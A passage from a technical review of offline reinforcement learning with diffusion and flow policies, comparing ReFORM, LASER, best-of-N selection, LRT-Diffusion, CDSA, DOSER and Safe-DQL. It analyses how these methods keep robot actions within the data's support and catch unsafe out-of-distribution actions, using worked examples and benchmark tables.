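The loss contains only the critic's estimate, with no term for distance from the data and so no weight to tune. Because g is a flow, its noise can form several clusters, whereas the noise from DSRL's squashed Gaussian forms only one.

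An ordinary Euler step could carry the noise out of the ball. ReFORM first takes the step as usual,

$$\hat z=z_k+v\,\Delta t,$$

where v is the velocity of g and Δt is the step size. If ẑ is still in the ball, it becomes the next point. If it isn't, let n = ẑ/‖ẑ‖ be the direction from the centre to ẑ, and remove the part of the step that points along n:

$$z_{k+1}=\hat z-\langle v\,\Delta t,\;n\rangle\,n .$$

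Why does this always end inside the ball? The step vΔt equals ẑ − z_k, and the component of ẑ along n is its length, so

$$\langle v\,\Delta t,\,n\rangle=\|\hat z\|-\langle z_k,n\rangle .$$

Since ẑ = ‖ẑ‖n, substituting this into the rule gives

$$z_{k+1}=\|\hat z\|\,n-\big(\|\hat z\|-\langle z_k,n\rangle\big)\,n=\langle z_k,n\rangle\,n .$$

The vector n has length 1, so the new point z_{k+1} has length |⟨z_k, n⟩|, which is at most ‖z_k‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If z_k is in the ball, then z_{k+1} is too. The starting point w is in the ball, so every later point is as well. This is Theorem 1 of the paper.

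In two dimensions, R is about 1.41. If the noise is at (1, 0) and the next step is (0.5, 1), the step ends at (1.5, 1), which has length 1.80 and lies outside the ball. The direction n is (0.83, 0.55), so ⟨z_k, n⟩ is 0.83 and the corrected point is (0.69, 0.46). The noise's length has fallen from 1 to 0.83. Despite the method's name, the point doesn't reflect off the surface or stop there. A corrected step can never take the noise further from the centre.

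### What the theorem covers

Write p_BC for the clone's action distribution under its own uniform noise, and p̃_BC for its distribution under the noise from g. Theorem 2 states that

$$\operatorname{supp}(\tilde p_{\mathrm{BC}})\subseteq\operatorname{supp}(p_{\mathrm{BC}}).$$

The support of the clone is the set of actions f(z) for z in the ball. By Theorem 1, the generated noise stays in the ball, so f maps it to an action in that set. β doesn't appear in the theorem. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned policy provably avoids out-of-distribution actions, but this follows only if the clone never produces any.

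ReFORM also distills the clone into a one-step copy, as Flow Q-Learning does, to shorten the chain of gradients. It uses this copy both to train g and to compute the critic's targets. The theorem's argument also applies to the copy, but it then shows only that actions stay within the copy's range, which may differ from the flow's.

Restricting the noise still makes some actions impossible, because a continuous map takes a ball to a bounded set. In the obstacle example, a reasonably accurate clone with noise from −1 to 1 would not produce a swerve of 3, however highly the critic rated it. This prevents the policy from selecting extreme actions when a critic's estimates keep rising beyond the edge of the data.

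The gap between the modes is a different matter. A ball is connected, so a clone that swerves both left and right also has every action in between in its support. Suppose the noise is uniform on [−1, 1] and the clone's map has a Lipschitz constant of 100. The noise interval that leads into the collision zone is then at least 0.01 wide, which is 0.5% of the range. Suppose it runs from −0.005 to 0.005. The generator can choose any part of the range, and the collision rate depends entirely on which part it chooses:

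| Noise that g feeds to the clone | Collision rate | Satisfies Theorem 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 0.5% | yes |
| Uniform on [0.1, 1] | 0% | yes |
| Uniform on [−0.05, 0.05] | 10% | yes |
| Uniform on [−0.005, 0.005] | 100% | yes |

To produce the last row, g only has to multiply its input by 0.005. This map is very smooth, and no step comes near the edge of the ball, so the correction never applies. The loss does not penalize this either. If the critic rates collisions above swerves by any margin, the generator with the lowest loss always collides. With a KL penalty of weight α towards the same clone, the critic would have to rate collisions 5.3α higher than swerves for half of the actions to be collisions.

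Gradient descent might not find this generator. The gradient on the noise is the critic's slope multiplied by the slope of f, which is 100 in the gap and about 0.25 at the centre of a cluster. The same critic slope therefore produces a gradient about 400 times as large in the gap as at the centre of a cluster. This larger gradient quickly drives the noise out of the gap if the critic correctly rates the collision zone low and its estimates fall towards the middle, but holds the noise there if the estimates rise towards the middle.

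The noise generator can also shrink the bridge without dropping a mode. If g stretches the noise by a factor of 10 around zero, the combined map has a Lipschitz constant of up to 1,000, and the minimum collision rate for an even split falls from 0.5% to 0.05%.

The claim that a generator could put all its probability on the bridge is inferred from the theorem and the Lipschitz bound. Zhang and colleagues don't report an experiment with a critic that overrates actions between modes. They acknowledge that ReFORM inherits any off-support errors from its clone, and suggest stricter cloning methods or a way to detect such errors. But selecting the noise can also make these errors more frequent, turning one that the clone makes once in 200 actions into one that the policy makes every time.

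### Forty tasks and a Gaussian variant

ReFORM's main experiments used OGBench, a collection of simulated tasks for offline learning. In one environment, a four-legged robot walks through a large maze. In the other three, a robot arm handles one cube, two cubes or several objects. Each environment has five tasks and two kinds of dataset, clean and noisy, which makes 40 settings. An expert policy generated the clean datasets, and a much worse policy with a lot of added noise generated the noisy ones.

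The baselines were DSRL, Flow Q-Learning and IFQL, which draws several actions from a cloned flow and executes the one with the highest estimated value. ReFORM kept the same settings throughout. DSRL and Flow Q-Learning used settings that their authors had tuned for each environment on clean data, and Zhang and colleagues also ran Flow Q-Learning with a tenth of the tuned penalty weight and with ten times that weight. A score of 0 is the lowest return of any method on a task, and 100 is the highest. Averaged over the 20 tasks of each kind, the scores were:

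| Method | Clean data | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| ReFORM | 83 | 78 |
| DSRL | 70 | 36 |
| Flow Q-Learning, tuned weight | 66 | 33 |
| Flow Q-Learning, a tenth of that weight | 26 | 70 |
| IFQL | 28 | 39 |

When the penalty for departing from the behaviour policy was given ten times its tuned weight, Flow Q-Learning averaged only 7 on the noisy data. A strong penalty of this kind limits how much the learned policy can improve on a bad behaviour policy, and ReFORM has no such penalty.

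The results behind these averages vary widely by task. DSRL beat ReFORM in the clean mazes (82 to 71) and on the noisy two-cube tasks (80 to 60), but it scored zero in all five noisy mazes. Part of ReFORM's lead on noisy data comes from the choice of settings. Nobody had retuned the baselines for those datasets, and a smaller weight more than doubled Flow Q-Learning's score. With its usual weight, Flow Q-Learning beat ReFORM in five of six older D4RL mazes. ReFORM also took about 80 minutes per million training steps, compared with 40 for Flow Q-Learning and 55 for DSRL.

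None of these scores counts off-support actions. The most direct evidence is a plot of a two-dimensional problem in which the critic's estimate rises towards two opposite corners. ReFORM reached both corners and stayed within the estimated support of its clone. DSRL settled on one corner and stayed well inside the support, while Flow Q-Learning went outside the support. Both good regions are at the edges of the support, so the problem tests whether a method goes beyond the outer edge, but not whether it chooses actions in a gap within the support.

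Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant without the ball, in which both flows started from Gaussian noise and the steps had no correction. On the noisy one-cube tasks, this variant produced severe off-support errors and learned nothing. Theorem 2 would exclude nothing for it, and g could give the clone noise of any length.

An intermediate version kept the clone's Gaussian noise but restricted g to a ball containing a chosen share of that noise, from 10% to 90%. For a five-dimensional action, the ball's radius ranges from about 1.3 to 3.0. Results depended heavily on the share, and even the best choice did worse than ReFORM. Uniform noise removes the need to choose a share because noise is equally common everywhere in the ball during the clone's training.

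Replacing the second flow with a network that outputs a single noise vector, or with a squashed Gaussian, also lowered the score. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of multiple modes. A flow squashed into the ball by a hyperbolic tangent did worse too, because its gradients vanished.

### Why restricting support was not enough

In *LASER*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2026), much of the same team, found a further problem. They trained a policy in a two-dimensional world where an agent has to go around a wall to reach a target. Each action is a velocity, and a move into the wall leaves the agent where it is. The policy chose noise from a ball as the input to a cloned flow, and was trained only to maximise the critic's estimate. Agents that started on the left moved to the wall and stayed there.

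When Zhang and colleagues examined the state just before the wall, they found that the policy had reached the highest point of the critic's estimates, not the poor local maximum that getting stuck like this usually suggests. The estimates were wrong because the policy had become almost deterministic. The critic's targets kept using nearly the same next action, and the estimates developed a false peak there. This happened even though every action was inside the clone's support.

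Adding random noise to the next action in the critic's target removed the false peak, but the policy remained almost deterministic and still did poorly. The agents got around the wall when the objective also rewarded entropy, a measure of how spread out the generated noise is:

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim\pi_L}\big[Q(s,f(z))\big]+\alpha\,\mathcal H(\pi_L),\qquad \mathcal H(\pi_L)=-\int\pi_L(z)\log\pi_L(z)\,dz .$$

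Here π_L is the distribution of the noise that g produces. In a ball of volume V, the entropy equals log V minus the KL divergence from π_L to the uniform distribution. The problem therefore has the same form as the KL-penalised one, and its solution is

$$\pi_L^*(z)\;\propto\;e^{Q(s,f(z))/\alpha}\qquad\text{for }z\text{ in the ball.}$$

The argument needs V to be finite, which is another reason to use a ball.

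LASER's clone also uses uniform noise, and the exponential depends on z only through the action f(z). The action density is therefore the clone's density multiplied by exp(Q/α) and rescaled, which is the target of a KL penalty towards the clone. So in its ideal form, LASER restores the margin of 5.3α that ReFORM lacks. LASER fixes α at 0.1, but it also rescales the critic's gradients in every batch, so this margin doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of reward.

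Zhang and colleagues describe entropy and closeness to the behaviour policy as separate concerns. To test this, they trained the clone with uneven noise in the same ball, so that the two objectives no longer coincided. Success on one two-cube task was about the same. One task can't settle the question, but the result suggests that spreading the noise is useful even when it doesn't keep the policy close to the clone.

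Computing the entropy of a flow and its gradient is slow, so LASER uses adjoint matching. This method runs g forwards with added randomness and takes the critic's gradient at the final noise vector. It then carries that gradient backwards through a fixed reference flow to give every step a regression target. Adjoint matching trained 3.6 times as fast as backpropagation through g and gave more stable results. At the end of sampling, LASER projects the noise back into the ball. This can put a positive probability exactly on the ball's surface, where the entropy formula no longer holds, so Zhang and colleagues call the implementation an approximation.

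Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in ReFORM's correction. Suppose the noise is at (1, 0) in a ball of radius 1.41 and the next step is (0.5, 0), straight outwards. The step would end outside the ball, so the correction removes all of it and the noise stays at (1, 0), even if the critic's estimate is highest at the edge. On the two-cube tasks, 97% to 99% of ReFORM's steps would have left the ball without the correction. Since a corrected step never takes the noise further out, the generator could hardly move noise towards the edge. This accidentally keeps the noise spread out, and Zhang and colleagues think it acts as a hidden form of entropy regularisation and partly explains ReFORM's good results.

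They compared three versions on 20 cube tasks. All three restrict the noise to a ball, and the version without an entropy term simply maximises the critic's estimate. The average success rates were:

| Tasks | No entropy term | ReFORM | LASER |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cube, clean data | 68% | 93% | 98% |
| One cube, noisy data | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Two cubes, clean data | 51% | 65% | 77% |
| Two cubes, noisy data | 43% | 32% | 67% |

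LASER does much better than the version with no entropy term in every row. The case for ReFORM's hidden regularisation is weaker, because on two cubes with noisy data ReFORM did worse than the version without any regularisation. Success also depends on the amount of entropy. On one two-cube task with clean data, the success rate was 89% at the usual α, 50% when α was about three times as large, and 30% when it was a third as large.

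Across the 40 settings that ReFORM used, with three training runs per setting, LASER's average success rate was 12 percentage points above ReFORM's, 16 above DSRL's and 20 above Flow Q-Learning's. It came within 5% of the best method's success rate in 34 of them. On five harder puzzle tasks, LASER averaged 79%, compared with 42% for ReFORM.

Success rates can't show how much of this comes from staying in support. In the five noisy mazes, Flow Q-Learning averaged 95% with a penalty weight suited to the data, slightly above LASER's 93%, although its penalty doesn't keep actions in support. DSRL, which bounds the noise, never succeeded in these mazes. Like ReFORM, LASER relies on the clone to define the support, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that LASER inherits the clone's off-support errors.

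## Can off-support actions be avoided or caught at run time?

Restricting the noise narrows what a clone can output, but a clone with two modes can still produce actions between them. Several methods therefore act at run time by picking among multiple samples, steering the sampler, correcting its output, or checking an action before the robot executes it.

### Picking the best of several samples

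IDQL trains a diffusion policy by behavior cloning and doesn't use the critic to change it. Wang and colleagues describe in *Beyond Penalization* how the policy generates several candidate actions and IDQL selects among them by their Q-values. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of candidates. IFQL does the same with a behavior-cloned flow policy. IDQL trains its critic with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which fits values only to recorded actions. The critic's errors on candidate actions therefore don't enter its training targets, but at run time it still has to score candidates that may be unlike any action in the data.

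Selection adds no new actions, because every candidate comes from the clone. It does search the clone's rare outputs. If the clone collides with probability p, the chance that N independent candidates include at least one collision is

$$P(\text{at least one collision})=1-(1-p)^N .$$

With a 0.4% bridge and N = 32, this is 1 − 0.996³², or about 12%.

| Clone's collision rate | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
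|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 million | 2 in a million | 9 in a million | 4 in 100,000 |
| 0.064% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 7.9% |
| 0.4% | 3.2% | 12% | 40% |
| 4% | 28% | 73% | over 99% |

If the critic scores collisions even slightly above swerves, these are also the policy's collision rates. If it scores collisions lowest, the policy collides only when every candidate would, so drawing two candidates reduces a 0.4% rate to 0.0016%.

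There is a ceiling on the damage, however. Suppose the program always executes the highest-rated candidate, and let F(a) be the probability that a fresh sample has a lower estimate than a. Any of the N candidates can be a, and the other N − 1 must rank below it, so

$$\pi_N(a|s)=N\,\pi(a|s)\,F(a)^{N-1}\;\le\;N\,\pi(a|s).$$

No action can become more than N times as likely as it was under the clone. A KL penalty sets no such limit if the critic's error can be arbitrarily large. ReFORM's noise generator can turn a rare action into one the policy takes every time.

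Whether selection helps overall depends on how often the critic ranks the actions wrongly. Suppose N = 32, 0.4% of the clone's samples fall in the bridge, and the critic ranks collisions first in some states and last in all the others. In the states with the bad ranking, the selected action collides about 12% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the 32 candidates is a collision. The average collision rate is then below the clone's 0.4% if fewer than about 3.3% of states have the bad ranking. The remaining collisions would all occur in those states, where drawing more candidates makes a collision more likely.

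The same ceiling also limits improvement. An excellent action that the clone produces once in 10,000 samples appears among 32 candidates 0.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues compile scores for nine D4RL locomotion datasets, where IDQL averages 82.1 and Diffusion-QL, which changes the policy itself, averages 88.0.

### Steering with a likelihood-ratio test

*Calibrated LRT Guidance for Offline Diffusion Policies* (Sun and Cheng, 2026) introduces LRT-Diffusion, which uses a likelihood-ratio test during sampling to decide how far each denoising step should move towards better actions.

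Training begins with an IQL critic, which estimates Q(s, a) and a baseline value V(s) for the state. An action's advantage is Q − V. The program labels the 20% of recorded actions with the highest advantages as good, then trains one diffusion network with two output heads. The background head learns from all the data, and the good head learns only from the actions labelled good.

At step t, each head proposes a mean for the next, less noisy action. Call the background head's mean μ_u and the good head's mean μ_c. Both use the same standard deviation σ_t. After drawing the next point a_{t−1}, the sampler updates a running total:

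$$\ell\;\leftarrow\;\ell+\frac{\|a_{t-1}-\mu_u\|^2-\|a_{t-1}-\mu_c\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

The added term is the log of the ratio of the two heads' densities at that point. It is positive if the point is closer to the good head's mean. For example, if μ_u is 0.8, μ_c is 1.0 and σ_t is 0.2, a draw of 1.0 adds 0.5 and a draw of 0.8 subtracts 0.5.

The total controls a gate β_t between 0 and 1 (not the behaviour policy), which sets the mean of the next step:

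$$\mu_t=\mu_u+\beta_t(\mu_c-\mu_u),\qquad \beta_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell-\tau)/\delta}} .$$

τ is a threshold and δ sets how abruptly the gate opens. With τ = 5.6 and δ = 1, the gate starts at 0.004, so the sampler follows the background head almost exactly. The gate reaches one half when ℓ reaches 5.6. Sun and Cheng found that ℓ usually stays near zero in the early, noisy steps and passes the threshold late, if at all.

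To set τ, the user chooses a false-activation rate α, such as 5%. The program runs the sampler 3,000 to 5,000 times on held-out states and records the final totals. It then puts τ at the value that a fraction α of them exceed. Changing τ also changes the sampler, so the program repeats this several times. Once the threshold has settled, Sun and Cheng prove that with probability 1 − ζ,

$$P(\ell\ge\tau)\;\le\;\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\zeta}},$$

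where n is the number of simulated runs. For n = 5,000 and 95% confidence, the second term is 1.9 percentage points. That is acceptable for a target of 10% but of little use for one of 0.1%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million runs.

A classical result shows that, among all tests with the same false-activation rate, this one is the best at telling which of two fixed heads generated a path. But the sampler generates the path, so the accumulating evidence consists of the sampler's own random draws. This evidence adds no information about the obstacle and can't correct a good head that learned from a faulty critic's labels.

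### Returns, off-support rates and the gate's error rate

Sun and Cheng compare three samplers built on the same trained diffusion model. One uses the gate, one adds the critic's gradient at each denoising step, and one does both. They count an action as off-support if it is unusually far, by a nearest-neighbour test, from the actions recorded in similar states. Each table cell gives the unnormalised return followed by the off-support rate, at the setting with the highest average return.

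| Dataset | Gate | Critic's gradient | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 329; 1.8% | 363; 6.3% | 366; 6.7% |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 558; 1.1% | 598; 13.1% | 615; 13.9% |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 315; 0.4% | 373; 3.8% | 375; 3.9% |
| Hopper, medium | 744; 9.2% | 1,176; 9.3% | 1,197; 11.3% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 3,526; 3.6% | 4,404; 5.1% | 4,452; 5.0% |
| Walker2d, medium | 568; 10.8% | 2,282; 5.3% | 2,448; 4.9% |

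On the three replay datasets, which mix data from different stages of an agent's training, the gate greatly reduced the off-support rate and lowered returns by 7% to 16%. On the medium datasets it lowered returns far more, and on Walker2d it also produced about twice as many off-support actions as the critic's gradient did. Adding the critic's gradient to the gate removed most or all of the gate's advantage on the replay data. The comparison doesn't include a sampler that uses only the background head, so it doesn't show how much the gate improves on plain cloning.

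The false-activation rate is not the off-support rate. A policy can leave the support whether the gate opens or stays shut, so its total off-support rate is

$$\eta=\alpha\,P(\text{off}\mid\text{opened})+(1-\alpha)\,P(\text{off}\mid\text{stayed shut}).$$

Sun and Cheng bound η by roughly α, but only by assuming that the second probability is close to zero, meaning that the background clone already stays in support. Suppose instead that a clone has a 0.4% bridge and collides at that same rate with the gate shut. Setting α to 0.1% then leaves the collision rate at about 0.4% or slightly higher, because no choice of α removes the clone's own mistakes.

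A test on the Hopper replay data in *LRT-Diffusion* (2025), the longer version of the paper, illustrates the difference. With targets of 10%, 5% and 1%, only 0.05%, 0.1% and 0% of runs crossed the gate's threshold, but the off-support rates were 2.0%, 1.5% and 2.0%. At the 1% target, every off-support action came from a run that never crossed the threshold. Varying the share of data labelled good from 5% to 30% left the off-support rate between 1.7% and 1.9%, as expected if the good head had little influence.

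The same test then doubled the background head's noise without recalibrating the threshold. At the 1% activation target, the off-support rate rose to 19% and the return fell from 317 to 145. A user who monitored only the activation rate would have missed this failure, because activations rose to only 0.85%, still below the target.

Sun and Cheng also give a condition for the gate to produce better actions than the critic's gradient. Let ε_in be the critic's largest error inside the support and ν the amount by which its largest error outside is greater. The gate's advantage in true value is then at least

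$$\Delta_{\hat Q}-2\varepsilon_{\text{in}}-\nu\,(\eta_{\text{gradient}}+\eta_{\text{gate}}),$$

where Δ_Q̂ is the gate's advantage according to the critic. If ε_in is 1 and ν is 50, the off-support rates in the table's first row require the critic to rate the gated actions 6.1 higher. But the rival sampler follows the critic's gradient upward, so the critic will usually prefer the rival's actions. The condition is valid, but it can seldom certify the gate.

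### Correcting an action

A program can also move an action towards the data after the policy has produced it. *CDSA* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for policies from any offline algorithm. It trains two diffusion models on the dataset: g estimates how the log-density of a state-action pair changes with the action, and h estimates how it changes with the state.

An action can't change the current state, but it can influence the next one. A third network I, called an inverse dynamics model, therefore predicts which action would move the robot from s towards the more familiar state s + h. The executed action is

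$$a=a_o+K_1\,g(s,a_o)+K_2\,I\big(s,\;s+h(s,a_o)\big),$$

where a_o is the policy's original action, and K₁ and K₂ set the strength of the corrections.

The first correction works well in the obstacle example if the gradient is exact. At a = 0.5, the edge of the collision zone, the gradient is +50, so with K₁ = 0.01 and K₂ = 0 the action moves to 1, the centre of the right-hand cluster. An action of 0.02 moves to 0.96. The gradient is zero at a = 0, exactly in the middle, so an action there does not move.

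A learned gradient is likely to be smoother. With the gradient smoothed over 0.2 to either side, as before, an action of 0.02 moves only to 0.10, still inside the obstacle. Only actions more than 0.1 from the middle leave the obstacle after one correction. The correction is therefore weakest near the middle, where the sampler also has the most difficulty. It also moves actions towards the nearer cluster, even if the other route is better.

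The second correction needs careful scaling because it adds part of a complete action rather than part of the difference between two actions. If the policy and the inverse model both output a swerve of 1, setting K₂ = 0.5 increases it to 1.5. Liu and colleagues report that the method improved two existing offline algorithms on D4RL and raised success in the AntMaze navigation tasks by up to 40.5%. These results don't measure how many actions moved into or out of the support.

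*REACH* uses failures during execution. An error detector identifies a recent history of observations and actions as out-of-distribution, and the method turns that history into a negative prompt, which steers the diffusion policy away from similar behaviour. Negative prompts come from image generation, where a user can specify what a picture should not contain. A common formula for the predicted noise there is

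$$\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{neg}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\text{pos}}-\epsilon_{\text{neg}}),$$

with w above 1 to push the sample away from the negative prompt.

*REACH* reports better performance in simulation and on real robots. Its detector needs a history that has already gone wrong, so the method is better suited to recovery than to preventing a first collision. Moving away from a failure doesn't necessarily lead back to the data. Suppose the positive prompt predicts a swerve of 1.0 and the negative prompt predicts 0.4. With w = 2, the formula gives 1.6, which avoids the obstacle but lies six standard deviations beyond the centre of the right-hand cluster.

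### Distance and likelihood

A detector scores how unusual each action is and flags those beyond a cut-off. Nearest-neighbour detectors use the distance to recorded actions as the score. Sun and Cheng's version first finds the 50 recorded states most similar to the current one, then sets the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the distances for those neighbours. This improves on the test behind RAMAC's off-support rates, which pools the data and ignores the state. Sun and Cheng use their test to compare policies and don't report its accuracy. A cut-off at the 95th percentile would presumably flag about 5% of new actions from the original drivers, so a rate of 2% doesn't mean that 2% of actions are dangerous.

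The test is weakest in rarely visited states. Sun and Cheng note that many states in offline datasets occur only once or with only a few actions. The 50 states nearest to one of these may then include different situations. If only five recorded drivers faced an obstacle at a certain speed, the other 45 neighbours may come from an empty road, where steering straight ahead is normal.

Measuring an action chunk's distance from the data can also miss an error in a single coordinate when the chunk has many dimensions. Two independent draws from a 56-dimensional standard normal are typically about 10.6 apart, with a standard deviation of about 1. If one coordinate is wrong by three standard deviations, the typical distance rises only to about 11, which is well within the ordinary variation from the other 55 coordinates. Real action chunks vary in fewer directions, which reduces the problem but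 doesn't remove it.

Likelihood detectors instead flag an action if its density under the clone is low. They work almost perfectly in the obstacle example with the exact density, but a learned density can be badly wrong. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that variational autoencoders and Glow, a normalising flow, often assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. The clone's density is also an extrapolation in rarely visited states, so the detector may be least accurate in the states where it is most needed.

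Even an exact density can be misleading in high dimensions. The centre of a 56-dimensional standard normal has a density about a trillion times that of a typical sample, yet samples almost never fall near it because the region around it has so little volume. A likelihood test would accept the centre, and so would a distance test, since the centre is closer to typical samples than they are to one another. Researchers have proposed typicality tests, which flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones.

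### Adding noise and removing it

DOSER, the method in *Beyond Penalization*, avoids computing a density. Like Chen and colleagues' trust-region penalty, it measures a diffusion clone's error in recovering an action from a noisy copy, but it uses the error to flag actions:

$$E(s,a)=\big\|a-D(a+\sigma\epsilon,\,s,\,\sigma)\big\| .$$

D is the clone's prediction of the clean action, and σ is the noise level. DOSER flags the action if its error E exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on recorded actions.

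Wang and colleagues tested the detector on 5,000 recorded samples and 5,000 synthetic off-support samples made with three sizes of noise. AUROC is the probability that a random off-support sample gets a higher score than a random recorded one.

| Noise in the synthetic samples | Off-support samples caught | Recorded samples flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 0.9% | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 97% | 0.9% | 0.998 |
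| 5.0 | 100% | 0.9% | 1.00 |

The detector missed 42% of the mildest cases at the cut-off used, despite an AUROC of 0.96, so a good overall ranking doesn't guarantee few misses. In a simpler test, where an agent moved along a line towards a target, the diffusion detector separated familiar from unfamiliar actions better than an ensemble of models, a network with random dropout or an autoencoder. That task has one best direction in each state, so it doesn't test whether the detector catches actions that fall between modes.

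The noise level matters a great deal in such a gap. DOSER draws it at random from a distribution with a median of 0.5. The detection rates below are for an ideal denoiser in the obstacle example, with the cut-off set separately at each noise level:

| Noise level | Cut-off percentile | Swerves flagged | Actions at 0 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99th | 1% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 99th | 1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80th | 20% | 94% |

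Noise at a level of 0.5 carries about 2.5% of recorded swerves past the midpoint. The denoiser then reconstructs a right swerve as a left one, with an error between 1 and 2. These errors raise the cut-off, set at the 99th percentile, to about 1.5. The middle of the obstacle is 1 away from either cluster, so its error never reaches the cut-off. Less noise would solve the problem here, but the best level depends on how far apart the modes are. Wang and colleagues recommend testing several noise levels, which makes the result less dependent on a single draw.

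A percentile cut-off also flags a fixed share of the recorded data, and the flagged actions can be mostly rare behaviour. If 1% of drivers take the left-hand route and the clone models it poorly, a cut-off at the 99th percentile could remove that route entirely. The same could happen to every action in a rare state. Wang and colleagues used the 99th percentile for most locomotion datasets, but for some with narrower data they used the 80th, which flags a fifth of the recorded actions.

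### Beneficial and harmful departures

DOSER uses its detector to train the critic, and the actor that runs after training is an ordinary Gaussian policy squashed into the permitted range. To sort flagged actions into beneficial and harmful ones, DOSER predicts two next states with a learned dynamics model, s′_π for the flagged action and s′* for a*, the highest-valued of ten actions from the diffusion clone.

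If s′_π is unfamiliar or worth less than s′*, DOSER pushes the action's Q-value towards the lowest value possible in the task. Otherwise it pushes the Q-value towards

$$0.9\,\big[Q(s,a^*)+V(s'_\pi)-V(s'^*)\big].$$

Suppose the best swerve has a Q-value of 10 and leads to a state worth 9. If hard braking is absent from the data but leads to a familiar state worth 11, its target is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, and the actor may learn to brake.

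The dynamics model learns from the same dataset, but it has to predict the results of actions outside it. If no recorded driver hit an obstacle, the model may predict that a car steering straight at one will continue along the road, as it would if the road were empty. That predicted state resembles states in the data and has a high estimated value, so DOSER would reward the action that causes the collision. The rule also compares only the next states, not the immediate rewards, so an action with a large immediate penalty can count as beneficial if the next state has a high estimated value.

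Wang and colleagues name the accuracy of the detector and the dynamics model as a limitation. Their bound on the critic's error includes a term that multiplies the detector's misclassification rate by γ/(1 − γ), the largest possible value and an unknown constant. When γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so if the constant is 1, the bound allows a misclassification rate of 1% to produce an error about as large as the largest possible value.

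On the nine locomotion datasets, DOSER averaged 93.2, compared with 88.7 for DTQL. A version of DOSER that penalised every flagged action averaged 91.6, and one that penalised only the harmful ones averaged 92.1. At least on these tasks, penalising every flagged action therefore achieved most of the score, and sorting the actions and rewarding the beneficial ones added 1.6 points.

### After rejecting an action

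DOSER's score needs only a state and an action, so a program could also use it to check actions before execution. The simplest response to a flag is to draw another sample. If the detector misses a share m of collisions and wrongly flags a share f of swerves, the collision rate among accepted actions is

$$p'=\frac{p\,m}{p\,m+(1-p)(1-f)} .$$

With a 0.4% bridge, the rate falls to 0.17% using DOSER's results on the mildest synthetic actions (m = 42%, f = 0.9%), and to about 0.01% using its results at noise 1.0. Real bridge actions may be easier or harder to detect than these synthetic ones.

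Combining a detector with best-of-N selection loses some of this improvement. If 0.17% of the samples the detector accepts are collisions, a set of 32 accepted samples will include at least one collision about 5% of the time. A critic that overrates collisions will then select one that the detector missed.

Resampling works when most of the policy's actions are acceptable. In an unfamiliar state, the detector may flag nearly all of them, and drawing more samples wastes time. The program then needs a fallback, such as the safe behaviour that He and colleagues' lookup table triggers for unfamiliar images. The fallback must also suit the situation, since braking is sensible before an obstacle but can be dangerous in fast traffic. If the data contain no braking, the detector will flag that too, so someone has to establish its safety by other means.

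These methods all take time to run. Best-of-N uses N times the computation, though it can generate its candidates in parallel. DOSER's test needs one network evaluation per noise level, while computing a flow's likelihood requires running the sampler backwards. A nearest-neighbour test searches the dataset or an index of it. The trajectory-variance test of Aithal and colleagues reuses the sampler's own predictions, but it needs a sampler with enough steps.

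Suppose a robot must choose an action every 50 milliseconds, and that drawing a sample takes 10 milliseconds and checking it takes 1. The robot has time for four attempts in sequence. If the detector flags each sample independently with 1% probability, it rejects all four about once in 100 million decisions. If an unfamiliar state raises that probability to 90%, the detector rejects all four 66% of the time, and the robot's safety then depends mainly on its fallback.

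## Is staying close to the data the same as being safe?

Support constraints and detectors test whether an action is similar to those in the data. Harm depends on what the action does, so a familiar action can be dangerous and an unfamiliar one harmless. The obstacle example covers every combination if we suppose that the left-hand route crosses into the oncoming lane just before a blind bend, and that the road has a wide, flat verge on the right.

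| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Swerving to +1, within the lane | Swerving to −1, into the oncoming lane |
| Off-support | Swerving to +1.6, onto the verge | Steering at 0, into the obstacle |

Staying close to the data is not the same as being safe. Half of the recorded drivers swerved left, and perhaps all of them avoided a crash only by luck. A policy that copies them perfectly takes the same risk each time it swerves left, and it will eventually hit a lorry.

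No density threshold separates the safe actions from the unsafe ones. The density is as high at −1 as at +1. It is about 250 times higher at the edge of the collision zone than at +1.6, so a threshold low enough to permit the verge also permits some collisions. Benchmark results can show the same mismatch between closeness to the data and safety. On Hopper, RAMAC's diffusion policy took fewer off-support actions than ORAAC but had lower returns in its worst episodes.

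### Dangerous actions in the data

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 tasks from the DSRL benchmark, which is unrelated to the noise-steering method of the same name. In these tasks, simulated robots earn reward for doing the task and incur cost for unsafe behaviour. A policy trained to imitate all the data exceeded the cost limit on nine of the 12 tasks, and reached 31 times the limit on one of them.

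Their method, Safe Diffusion Q-learning (Safe-DQL), extends Diffusion-QL with critics that estimate future cost. The policy minimises

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_d(\theta)-\eta\,\mathbb E\big[Q_r(s,a)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\max\big(Q_c(s,a)-\kappa,\,0\big)\big],$$

where κ is the permitted cost and λ the weight of the penalty. Q_r is the lower of two reward estimates and Q_c the higher of two cost estimates, so disagreement between critics makes an action look less rewarding and more dangerous. Suppose κ is 10 and the cost critics give the left swerve 12 and 15 and the right swerve 3 and 4. The left swerve then incurs a penalty of 5λ and the right swerve none. The policy may still prefer the left if its estimated reward is more than 5λ/η higher.

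The table compares Safe-DQL with cloning on five of the tasks. Each cell gives the reward followed by the cost.

| Task | Clone of all data | Clone of safe data only | Safe-DQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 0.72; 31.31 | 0.37; 2.35 | 0.73; 0.06 |
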